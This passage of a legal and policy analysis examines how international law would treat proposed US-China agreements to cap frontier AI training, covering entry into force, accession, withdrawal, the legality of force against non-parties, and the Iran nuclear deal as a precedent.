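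The drafters seem to expect a binding text. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes a bilateral agreement that other nations would join later. It uses the word "treaty" in places and explains what the draft "obliges" states to do. The November report proposes a gradual path to the agreement, in which the United States and China would begin with a joint declaration by their leaders and voluntary disclosures, and a "formalized international agreement" would come only in the fourth of six stages.

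However, a court would look for the intention of the states that signed and give little weight to what researchers in California meant. If American and Chinese negotiators started from the September draft and deliberately replaced every "shall", that history would be evidence that the agreement was not a treaty, much as the negotiating history of the South China Sea declaration was. If they adopted the November text without discussing its status, the wording would probably decide the matter. Jan Klabbers and Aust would reach the same result here, because the text contains real commitments and shows an intention to be bound.

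The two governments could still prevent the agreement from being a treaty by adding a sentence stating that it is not legally binding. Under the International Law Commission's draft conclusions, such a disclaimer is "normally sufficient". It would fit poorly with Articles XII and XV, which authorise military force and restrict withdrawal, so a careful negotiator would rewrite both.

### Which gaps the Vienna Convention fills

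The MIRI draft covers amendment, withdrawal and domestic enforcement, but none of its articles explains how a state becomes a party. The September draft has the same omissions. The Vienna Convention supplies rules for most of them:

| Matter | MIRI draft | Rule if the final text has no clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How states consent | no clause | no default; depends on what the negotiating states agreed |
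| Accession | no clause | all the parties must agree, unless the negotiating states arranged otherwise (Article 15) |
| Entry into force | mentioned four times, but with no condition | all the negotiating states must consent (Article 24) |
| Depositary | no clause | states send documents directly to one another (Article 78) |
| Reservations | no clause | allowed if compatible with the treaty's object and purpose (Article 19) |
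| Languages | no clause | every authenticated language version is equally authoritative (Article 33) |
| Domestic enforcement | mainly Article IX | not needed |
| Amendment | Article XIV | not needed |
| Withdrawal | Article XV | not needed |

The lack of a depositary would cause little trouble between two governments, which can exchange documents directly, but it would be a nuisance with fifty parties. The Coalition Technical Body could take on the role later. It could not receive the first ratifications, because the agreement that creates it would not yet be in force.

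The lack of a clause on reservations is more serious. A reservation is a statement a state makes when it joins, to exclude or modify the effect of a provision on itself. Article VIII of the draft forbids parties to assist banned AI research, including by "teaching" or "publishing" it, and requires them to prevent such research by anyone in their jurisdiction. In the United States, these obligations could conflict with the First Amendment, and the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights.

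The United States has used reservations to handle such conflicts before. When it ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, it excluded any duty to restrict speech that the Constitution protects. In an agreement between two states, a reservation like this amounts to a new offer, which China could accept or refuse. If many states joined, each might want to exclude something different. The Chemical Weapons Convention prevents this by prohibiting reservations to its articles. An AI agreement could do the same if the negotiators resolved the free-speech problem in the text.

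### When would the 120 days begin?

Under Article V, each party has 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find its large chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. This is one of the draft's most important deadlines, but no provision determines when the agreement enters into force.

Suppose the presidents of the United States and China sign on 1 March. If they meant their signatures to bind their countries, the agreement enters into force that day and the deadline is 29 June. If they meant to ratify afterwards, and the United States is the second to ratify, on 1 October, the deadline is 29 January. An undeclared cluster of 5,000 chips in July would breach the agreement in the first case but not in the second. The Vienna Convention does not settle which case applies.

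The problem would be worse if more states negotiated the text. With twenty, the default rule would let a single parliament keep the 120-day period from ever starting.

The date of entry into force also affects how the agreement treats existing models. Under Article II, any further training of an AI created before that date counts as post-training, which is lawful up to 10²³ FLOP and monitored above 10²². A company could keep a model from a 10²⁶ FLOP run that finished the day before entry into force, but the same run would break the rules if it finished the day after. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to rush their largest runs. A government that encouraged the rush after signing might violate its interim duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, but that would be difficult to prove.

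If a state such as Brazil joined two years after entry into force, it would already have missed the 120-day deadline on a literal reading. The sensible reading is that the 120 days run separately for each party. The drafters could make this explicit by adding the words "for it", as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sets a deadline of thirty days after the convention enters into force "for it", meaning for the party concerned.

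Scher and colleagues also consider a staged timetable, in which states would declare clusters of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those of more than 10,000 in the next thirty. They worry that the extra time might help states hide their smaller clusters. A clear starting date would matter even more under a staged timetable, since a disagreement of two weeks about that date could use up the entire first stage.

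### Joining an agreement that two states control

Almost every country is meant to join eventually, but without an accession clause, a fiftieth country would probably need the consent of the other forty-nine to join.

Refusal would harm the state left out. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI sets a presumption against selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside the agreement. This is supposed to encourage states to join, but one hostile party could also deprive a neighbour of advanced chips by keeping it out. India, for example, would have good reason to worry if Pakistan joined first.

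A lawyer might get round this by arguing from the drafting records, or from provisions plainly written with more parties in mind, that the negotiating states had agreed to allow accession. The Executive Council could also amend the agreement to add an accession clause, since Article XIV lets it adopt amendments by its own consensus.

The other parties may suggest amendments and would receive an explanation of any that the council proposed, but they would have no vote. Japan could therefore join and later have duties that only the United States and China had accepted. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment normally does not bind a party that rejects it, but a treaty can provide otherwise. By approving the agreement, the Japanese parliament would in effect also be approving future amendments that it had never seen.

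The September draft gave smaller states much more protection. An amendment needed support from a third of the parties before the others would formally consider it, and a single objection could stop it from taking effect. That rule would make it hard to update the agreement as quickly as the technology changes, which is presumably one reason the drafters abandoned it. But a third country would have to accept a great deal under the November version, and would also have to give up its chips to leave.

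For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues suggest a special agreement like its existing one for nuclear inspections. This agreement would have to do more than admit inspectors, because Taiwan would still be outside the main agreement. Unless the special agreement treated Taiwan as a party for the purposes of Article VI, there would be a presumption against selling manufacturing equipment to its chipmakers.

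### Leaving without any chips

Article XV of the MIRI draft begins with the standard "supreme interests" wording, but its notice period is twelve months, twice that of the test-ban treaty. During that time, the departing state must help inspectors ensure it cannot develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either send all its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures go beyond what they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses.

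Nothing in the law of treaties forbids such terms, and a departing state must comply with them until its notice expires.

The draft does not specify what happens if the state keeps its chips beyond the twelve months. If removal is a condition of withdrawal, the state remains a party and all the limits still apply to it. If removal is only a duty during the notice period, the state leaves on time but remains responsible for breaking that duty. The wartime rule in the convention banning anti-personnel mines avoids this doubt by delaying the withdrawal itself. Article XV could similarly provide that a withdrawal takes effect only once inspectors have certified the removal.

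That would be stricter than it looks, because the same inspectors answer to the Executive Council, and the United States or China could try to delay a rival's withdrawal by disputing the certificate. A deadline for the inspectors' decision and an appeal to an independent tribunal would help prevent such delays.

A simpler objection is that few governments would join on these terms. A state that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres would know that it could never withdraw and keep them. It might accept this if it thought, as the draft's preamble suggests, that superintelligence was likely to kill everyone. A government that thought the risk was real but small would probably want withdrawal to be easier.

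### Force against states outside the agreement

Article XII allows any party to take "Protective Actions" against a state or other actor that is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies, the party must first try sanctions or similar measures. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop, but it does not need prior approval, and the Executive Council only reviews the action.

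The article applies to parties, to states that have withdrawn and to states that never joined. The legal position of each is different.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a state that never joined the agreement has no obligations under it. The parties can generally refuse to sell that state chips, subject to their trade treaties, but the state does not break the agreement by running its own data centre. Article XII therefore makes little sense when it describes a non-party as acting "in violation of" the limits on training. Article II also assumes that anyone who exceeds those limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the computing power that the draft allows, so a non-party that trained a similar model could become a target.

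Two states cannot gain a right to bomb a third by signing a treaty with each other. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the use of force, and under Article 103 the Charter prevails over any other treaty. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51, but that article applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent. Calling a training run an armed attack would be a considerable stretch, particularly if the developers sincerely believed their system would be safe. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it considered a future threat in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter.

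Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 2025 Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. These show that states sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but they are much weaker evidence that doing so is lawful, since other governments have disputed the legality of such attacks.

The argument is stronger when the target is a party to the agreement, because a state can consent to foreign military action on its own territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, gives the union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. That right depends on a decision by the union's assembly, whereas Article XII would let a party act alone. Lawyers also disagree about whether consent given years in advance still binds a state that objects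 to an actual attack.

A state that has withdrawn falls somewhere between a party and a non-party. Withdrawal normally ends a state's obligations, but Article 70 of the Vienna Convention lets a treaty provide otherwise. Article XV of the draft does so by keeping former parties subject to Article XII. An attacker could argue that the state had agreed to this condition when it joined. The former party would answer that it had withdrawn its consent, and most governments would probably be reluctant to accept that a state can permanently sign away its protection from attack.

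Article XII, on military force, could make the whole agreement void. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot contract out of it. The International Law Commission includes the prohibition of aggression among these norms. Article 44 of the Convention does not allow a court to remove only the offending clause in such a case, so the limits on training and the chip inspections would be void too. A court would try hard to avoid this result, probably by reading Article XII as permitting only what the UN Charter already permits. The draft requires surveillance to be consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law", and adding the same requirement to Article XII would make that reading easier.

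Threats could also invalidate a state's membership. If the United States and China forced a reluctant country to join by threatening unlawful air strikes, Article 52 would make the resulting treaty void. Governments at the Vienna conference condemned economic coercion in a separate declaration but did not add it to the article, so the sanctions that the drafters suggest would probably not void the treaty.

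A more secure way for the parties to act against states outside the agreement would be to ask the Security Council for a resolution that binds every UN member, as Resolution 1540 does on weapons of mass destruction. The United States and China could not pass one alone, since they would need nine votes and no veto from France, Russia or the United Kingdom.

### When should the limits end?

The MIRI draft has unlimited duration, and its articles do not specify when the parties should lift the limits. Elsewhere in the report, Scher and colleagues only suggest conditions, such as a record over several years of solving problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

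In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines an agreement to cap training compute that China and the members of NATO have signed, while a few weaker states remain outside. The paper separates conditions for raising the cap from conditions for ending the agreement. Finke checked the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Paris Agreement and several others, but found none that listed the achievements after which the whole treaty would lapse.

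Finke rates the options by how accurately they track the danger, how easy they are to verify, how much freedom they leave states and whether they have worked before. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it expires whether or not the danger has passed. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness for advanced AI would track the danger best, but no treaty has used anything like it, and experts might never agree that there had been enough progress.

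The recommendation combines several of these options:

- The agreement ends after five years.
- During that time, a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing the limits.
- If the parties cannot agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it.
- A party can leave because of extraordinary events on four months' notice.

The most important difference between Finke's plan and the MIRI draft is what happens when the parties disagree. Under Finke's plan, the limits lapse after five years unless the parties agree on something else, so a government that wants to resume training can wait for them to expire. Under the MIRI draft, the limits continue until the Executive Council agrees to change them, so either the United States or China can keep them in place. A fixed term would probably attract more states, but they might spend its last year preparing to race,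 a danger Finke recognises.

The two notice periods also have opposite purposes. MIRI wants twelve months so that inspectors have time to remove a departing state's chips. Finke is more worried that a state outside the agreement could suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up, and wants the parties to be free to respond before that happens. Finke's four months are based on the fastest completed construction of a frontier data centre. That period would be fairly short among the 86 agreements in Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau's data, at the 28th percentile.

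These aims are hard to combine. The MIRI draft gives states almost four months to gather their chips into declared sites, so a departing state could hardly remove all of them from its territory in the same time. Drafters who want both could let a party suspend the cap quickly if an outsider catches up but require a year's notice to leave, with inspections continuing throughout. The suspension clause would need a precise trigger, because otherwise states could use it to escape the cap without giving that notice.

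Finke suggests that the rise of a rival outside the agreement might also count as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because states that had negotiated rules for non-parties, like those in the MIRI draft, could hardly claim that they had not foreseen a capable non-party.

If there were no capable outsiders, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause, partly because the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships, was relatively successful. That treaty is a good precedent for a fixed minimum term, since no party could end it before the end of 1936. But it also had an exit clause, which Japan used, that let a party end the treaty when that term expired by giving two years' notice.

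### Three other proposals

Other researchers call their proposed agreements treaties. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation* appeared the same year. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten reviewed such proposals in 2025 and recommended a "conditional AI safety treaty".

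| Proposal | Main limit | Supervision | Question for negotiators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | ban on developing AI above a set amount of computing power | parties negotiate an international agency | what happens if those talks fail |
| Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (2023) | limits on training compute, alongside joint safety research | an international safety laboratory | who governs the laboratory |
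| Conditional treaty (2025) | strict oversight above a compute threshold | a network of AI safety institutes that can pause development | who decides that a risk is unacceptable |

A conditional agreement like the 2025 proposal would be as binding as an unconditional one. If states promise to stop a training run when auditors find an unacceptable risk, they have accepted a legal obligation that applies once the auditors report such a risk. The difficulty would be persuading China to obey a finding by an American institute, or the United States to obey a finding by a Chinese one.

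A duty to negotiate, like the one in the compute-cap treaty, can also be binding, but it normally requires only a serious effort to agree. If the parties negotiated in good faith and still could not agree on an agency, they would have met that duty, and the cap would continue without the agency meant to enforce it.

### What the missing clauses must settle

Negotiators would first have to decide who may join. Opening the agreement to every state would best serve its purpose, because superintelligence built anywhere would defeat that purpose. But membership gives a state access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. One solution would be to let any state accede but release the most sensitive equipment only after inspectors had checked its facilities. The accession clause should also let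 the European Union join, since the EU has its own law on advanced AI models and ratified the Council of Europe's convention itself. The draft's preamble mentions only states.

They would then need to choose whose ratification brings the agreement into force. The United States and China are the obvious minimum. Requiring only those two would be quick but would leave important parts of the chip supply chain uncovered. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies produce much of the specialised memory. Requiring the Netherlands and South Korea to ratify as well would close much of that gap, but either could then block entry into force. The test-ban treaty, which has a long list of required ratifications, has still not entered into force. It would be safer to require ratification only by the United States and China, let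 the chipmaking countries join immediately afterwards, and use export controls to cover the interval.

The exit clause should specify whether a state can leave before it has removed its chips. It should also specify what happens to the other parties if the United States or China leaves. Otherwise the agreement would continue without that country, perhaps with only one member on its Executive Council. Most members would presumably prefer to end the agreement or elect a new council.

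Finally, each state would have to pass some laws before the agreement took effect. Article IX requires every party to empower a domestic agency and to enact penalties where necessary, but only for restricted research. It does not mention penalties for hiding chips or conducting a banned training run, although Articles I, IV and V require states to prevent both. Other provisions would probably need legislation too, such as the requirements to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and to treat any contract that silences them as void. In the United States, the government might also have to compensate companies if it seized their chips.

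If the United States legislated as slowly after ratification as it did on chemical weapons, prosecutors could not charge anyone for hiding a cluster until more than a year after the 120-day deadline. The simplest remedy is to legislate before ratifying, as Britain does. The negotiators could write this into the agreement by requiring each state to submit its new laws with its ratification.

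## What difference would legal force make to a frontier AI agreement?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap AI training and one of them secretly broke the cap. The other would have a legal claim if the agreement were a treaty. If it were a political commitment, the wronged country could still protest, retaliate within the limits of its other obligations and drop its own promises. The difference is smaller than people often assume, because legal claims are hard to enforce against a great power.

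### After a breach of a treaty

The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, are the main statement of what a state owes after breaking an international obligation. They are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law. Under the articles, the state must stop the breach and make full reparation for the injury, which may mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation or giving "satisfaction", such as an apology.

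Reparation for breaking an agreement can be modest. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. New Zealand convicted two of them and, under a 1986 agreement made by exchange of letters, handed them over on condition that they spend three years at a French base in the Pacific. France brought both home early. In 1990 arbitrators found that France had broken the agreement, but they did not order it to send the agents back because the three years had run out. They held that publicly condemning France was sufficient satisfaction, and recommended that France pay two million dollars into a friendship fund.

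A banned training run would raise a similar problem. The offending state could delete the model, but its engineers would keep what they had learned. If the model had not yet harmed anyone, there would be little to compensate. The duty to stop would be more useful if someone discovered the run before it finished.

Vague treaty obligations are binding too. The Institut de Droit International (1983), an association of international lawyers, regarded duties to cooperate, negotiate or consult as legal obligations, with the usual consequences if they are violated. A government that had promised in a treaty to consult before a large training run would therefore be responsible for failing to do so, even if the run itself was lawful.

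The injured state may also take countermeasures. These are normally unlawful acts, such as suspending a different treaty obligation, that the law permits in order to make the offender comply. In 1978 France stopped Pan Am passengers from leaving their plane in Paris because the airline had switched to a smaller aircraft in London. The United States believed a 1946 treaty allowed the switch, and ordered a ban on some Air France flights to Los Angeles. The two governments agreed to arbitration before the ban took effect, and the arbitrators upheld the American response.

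Countermeasures must be temporary, and the UN General Assembly's text requires them to be "commensurate with the injury suffered". They may not involve force, so they could not justify the military strikes that the MIRI draft contemplates.

A court could order a remedy only if both states in the dispute had accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, during a case that Nicaragua had brought against it, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. Unless an AI treaty had its own clause giving a court jurisdiction, probably no court could hear a dispute between the two countries.

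### After a broken political commitment

Breaking a political commitment does not make a state legally responsible. In his first report to the United Nations, Forteau saw no disagreement on this point. The other participants therefore cannot take countermeasures. They can still use retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts such as cutting voluntary aid or expelling diplomats.

In *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, his report on the Inter-American guidelines, Hollis (2020) suggests that the consequences of breaking a political commitment may not differ much from those of breaking a treaty, apart from countermeasures. For example, he notes that when North Korea broke a political commitment to suspend uranium enrichment, the United States stopped the aid it had promised in return and encouraged international sanctions.

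| Response | Treaty | Political commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand reparation | yes | no |
| Retorsion | yes | yes |
| Countermeasures | yes, if proportionate and without force | no |
| Stop performing one's own side | only as the law of treaties allows, for instance after a material breach | at any time |
| Go to court | if both states have accepted jurisdiction | normally no |

For frontier AI, the most powerful response available may be retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful measures. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and it doesn't need a breach of an AI agreement to do so. A binding agreement would also restrain the victim of a breach. If a rival broke a non-binding cap, the other side could abandon the cap the same day, whereas under a treaty it would have to show that the breach was material.

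Forteau asks whether good faith might prevent a government from revoking a political commitment arbitrarily. He leaves the question open. Such a limit would be hard to establish without turning the commitment into a weak kind of treaty.

### Indirect legal effects

A political commitment can help to interpret a treaty. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a later agreement between the parties on what a treaty means "need not" be legally binding to be taken into account. For example, if an AI treaty capped "training" without defining it, a joint statement by all the parties that fine-tuning counts as training could help to settle whether the cap covers fine-tuning.

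Non-binding standards can also enter legal disputes. Hollis cites a 2011 ruling in which a World Trade Organization panel treated the standards of a dolphin-safe tuna programme as the relevant international standard for judging American labelling rules. Its Appellate Body reversed that finding in 2012 because countries could join the programme only by invitation. AI standards from a closed group of governments might face the same objection.

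A non-binding agreement might also count as consent. Forteau raises the possibility that it could make lawful an act that would otherwise violate a state's rights. If China made a political commitment to let American inspectors into a data centre, it could hardly call their visit a violation of its sovereignty, though it could withdraw permission for the next one.

Estoppel is more doubtful. It prevents a state from going back on a clear representation if another state has legitimately relied on it and would suffer as a result. In 2015 an arbitral tribunal held that the United Kingdom could not deny the binding force of undertakings about the Chagos Islands that it had given Mauritius and repeatedly reaffirmed. But the tribunal warned that a state cannot turn an expressly non-binding agreement into a binding commitment by relying on it. Hollis thinks some governments may still try the argument.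 If an AI agreement clearly stated that it was not binding, a country that dismantled its data centres in reliance on it would probably have no claim.

Domestic law offers a surer route. The United States implemented the Kimberley Process, a non-binding scheme against trade in conflict diamonds, through the Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act takes its definition of an AI system from non-binding work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Companies that break such laws face penalties, even though governments could repeal the laws without breaking international law.

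### The Iran nuclear deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action shows most of these effects. Iran concluded it in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment and accept closer inspection, and the others agreed to lift sanctions.

The Iran nuclear deal ran to more than a hundred pages, and its limits were as precise as those in many treaties. For fifteen years, for instance, Iran would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and enrich it to no more than 3.67 per cent. But nobody signed the text. It refers to "participants" and "voluntary measures", and says its commitments "come into effect" on a certain day, the phrase Anthony Aust recommended for non-binding texts. It has no clause on ratification, accession or withdrawal. The State Department told Congress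 in November 2015 that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and reflected political commitments.

The Security Council endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in Resolution 2231, six days after the deal was concluded. Hollis says the Council made some of the deal's terms obligatory. The resolution ended the UN sanctions on Iran, subject to conditions, and required all states to obey restrictions on nuclear and arms transfers. But it left the caps on Iran's enrichment in the political text, which the Council endorsed and called on states to support but did not turn into law.

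Resolution 2231 also had an unusual enforcement mechanism called snapback. Any participating state could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning.

President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. The deal was a political commitment, so he needed no legal grounds to leave it. American sanctions were fully back by November. Iran sued the United States at the ICJ under a 1955 treaty of friendship that gave the Court jurisdiction, not under the nuclear deal. In October 2018 the Court ordered the United States to remove obstacles to trade in medicine, food and aircraft safety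 parts while the case continued. The United States announced the same day that it was ending the 1955 treaty, but that did not stop a case Iran had already filed. In 2021 the Court decided that it could hear most of Iran's complaint.

Iran started to exceed the deal's limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by April 2021. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that the United States had left the deal, and most governments ignored its claim that UN sanctions had returned.

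France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. On 19 September, only four Council members voted for a draft resolution that would have kept the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China called the move void, partly because they thought the Europeans had not kept their own promises.

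When the old resolutions returned, Iran again had a legal duty to suspend all enrichment, whereas under the deal it had only been asked to limit enrichment. The European governments had used a political commitment to bring back binding rules that were stricter than the commitment. The mechanism depended on the Council's legal powers, and its effect now depends on which governments choose to apply the sanctions.

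Trump could still have left a treaty with a one-year notice clause, but the sanctions that the United States restored in 2018 would have breached it until the notice expired, and Iran might have had a claim for its losses. The Senate would almost certainly have refused to approve such a treaty, since 58 senators voted in September 2015 to advance a resolution against the deal, so the realistic alternative to a non-binding deal was probably no deal.

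### Why governments choose informality

Charles Lipson's 1991 article *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* gives four main reasons why governments choose informal agreements: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to keep the freedom to renegotiate, or to reach agreement quickly. One of his examples is the end of the Cuban missile crisis, when the Kennedy administration secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey; a treaty would have been too public and much too slow.

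Lipson also explains that governments make a less credible promise when they choose an informal deal over a treaty, because a state that breaks a treaty risks more of its reputation. Informal deals are easier to make partly because states can abandon them more easily.

In *The Design of International Agreements* (2005), Andrew Guzman uses a comparison with contracts to explain why governments that want each other to comply sometimes choose the weaker form. A company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other side, but when a state loses its reputation for breaking an agreement, the other side gains nothing of equal value. Harsher consequences therefore deter violations but increase the parties' combined loss from each violation that still happens.

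To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a state loses 2 units of reputation by breaking a political commitment and 10 by breaking a treaty, and that using a treaty cuts the chance of a violation from 20 to 10 per cent. If a violation harms the other parties by 3 units more than it benefits the violator, the expected joint loss is 1 unit under the political commitment (20 per cent of 5) and 1.3 under the treaty (10 per cent of 13), so the parties do better without legal force. If the net harm is 100 units, the expected losses are 20.4 and 11, and the treaty is clearly better.

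On this reasoning, someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone should want an AI agreement to be binding if legal force reduces the chance of cheating even slightly. Someone who thinks the limits are a mistake should prefer an agreement that states can break with few consequences. Much of the disagreement about the form of an AI agreement therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

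### Do treaties change what states do?

Guzman's argument assumes that legal force makes violations less likely, but the broadest review of the evidence is discouraging. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, published by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in 2022, gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and included a meta-analysis of the 82 of higher quality. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to improve the results in those fields.

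This evidence is limited because researchers cannot assign treaties to countries at random, and a government often ratifies because it already intends to comply, or because the problem the treaty addresses is getting worse in its country. The studies also cover only the treaties that somebody chose to measure, and they provide little evidence about treaties that nearly every country joined, since few outsiders are left for comparison. Most importantly, the review did not compare treaties with political commitments on the same subject, so a treaty that achieves little may still achieve more than a declaration would.

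Selection is a serious problem. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that states that had accepted a legal duty under the International Monetary Fund's rules not to restrict certain currency payments were less likely to restrict them. In 2005 Jana von Stein reanalysed the question and concluded that much of the apparent effect came from differences between the states that had accepted the duty and those that had not. But when Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for selection in a 2016 study of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they still found that the treaty had reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

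European environmental policy offers a closer comparison of the two forms. Jon Birger Skjærseth, Olav Schram Stokke and Jørgen Wettestad (2006) found that governments accepted ambitious targets more easily in non-binding texts, such as the North Sea declarations of the 1980s, but that binding rules still had an advantage in implementation. This finding fits the Iran deal fairly well, although the studies concerned pollution among friendly neighbours, not a technology race between rivals.

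### Arguments for a binding AI agreement

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) finds the best precedents for AI in the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, which combine legal obligations with inspections by a permanent organisation. Supporters of this model make three main arguments.

Legal force could make an agreement more durable. A new American president can abandon a political commitment on inauguration day, but the MIRI draft would require a year's notice before withdrawal. A notice period only delays an exit, and the United States has left several treaties, but even a delay could matter a great deal in AI because it would give a rival time to build more data centres of its own.

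Supporters also expect a treaty to lead governments to pass laws restricting private companies, and it would oblige them to keep those laws after an election. Yet the Kimberley Process produced domestic laws without a treaty, and a treaty does not guarantee that a legislature will act on time or at all. The United States passed its chemical weapons law eighteen months late. The advantage of a treaty is that the other parties have grounds for a legal complaint if a government fails to pass a required law or a new government repeals it.

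The third argument for legal force is that verification requires inspectors to have reliable access and protection from prosecution, and a treaty can guarantee both. Iran, for example, provisionally applied an additional inspection agreement under the nuclear deal but stopped in February 2021. Its older safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty still legally required it to admit inspectors to declared sites. But that duty did not secure their access after the attacks of June 2025, when Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the inspectors.

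*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that good verification may help bring about agreements. It also warns that verification could become much harder if algorithms improve or training is spread across many sites. If governments cannot detect a hidden training run, making a cap on training legally binding will not help them much.

Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply if they have no technical means of shutting down one another's chips. Reputation is valuable to a state that needs to trade with others afterwards, but Finke points out that it is uncertain how much a state with very advanced AI would need to. A government that believed it was months from a decisive advantage might not care whether it was breaking a treaty or a non-binding promise. Legal force would do more to restrain governments earlier, while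 they still expected to need partners.

### Arguments against

Treaties can be slow. More than two years after the Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature, only the EU had ratified it. Non-binding texts can attract wide support much faster. UNESCO's members, for example, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes the recommendation as a political commitment addressed to governments, not directly to companies.

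But a treaty can take effect quickly. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments negotiated a convention requiring states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. They adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October because it needed the consent of only three states. The disaster had made governments willing to act, and the convention required little more than sharing information. A cap on AI training would require far more, so its supporters cannot count on the same speed.

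Critics also argue that rules written into a treaty will become outdated. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, a limit on computing power that took three years to enter into force would by then permit models that would have required 27 times as much computing power when negotiators chose the limit.

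The usual way to keep a treaty current is to let an organisation update technical details without a new round of ratification. In 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention used a simplified procedure to add Novichok nerve agents to its lists of controlled chemicals, and the change took effect the next year. The MIRI draft similarly lets its technical body change definitions, subject to a veto by the Executive Council. Updates are then fast enough, but parliaments have less control over them.

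A treaty needs 67 votes in the US Senate if every senator is present, so 34 senators can block it. A political commitment avoids that vote, but a serious cap would probably need legislation anyway. If the president cannot find a majority in Congress to restrict American companies, other governments have good reason to doubt that the commitment will last.

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, oppose binding limits more generally. They think dialogue is wise but that it would be "foolish" for the United States to accept formal constraints. Their argument has four main parts:

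- Binding limits would give up the American lead in AI, which is important to national security.
- Authoritarian governments would cheat, so the limits would restrain only the countries that obey the law.
- Inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would refuse.
- Countries cannot agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means.

Both sides accept that the agreement Scher and colleagues propose would give up the American lead. Scher and colleagues consider the alternative far more dangerous. McBride and Thierer doubt that AI poses such extreme risks, and a reader who shares their view has little reason to give up the lead.

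Their argument about cheating depends on whether compliance can be verified, and it applies at least as strongly to a political commitment, which a government can break with fewer consequences. If cheating is likely and hard to detect, governments should accept no serious limits in any form. If inspectors can detect it, a treaty offers more remedies than a political commitment. McBride and Thierer observe that nuclear weapons need rare components, whereas the cost of training AI is changing quickly. Frontier training still needs thousands of specialised chips, however, and Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors count and monitor them. That requires less agreement about values than a treaty on "aligned" AI would, because governments can measure computing power without agreeing on what makes a model fair. Inspectors would still have to check how the chips were being used, so the objection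 about access to secret code still partly applies.

### From declarations to a treaty

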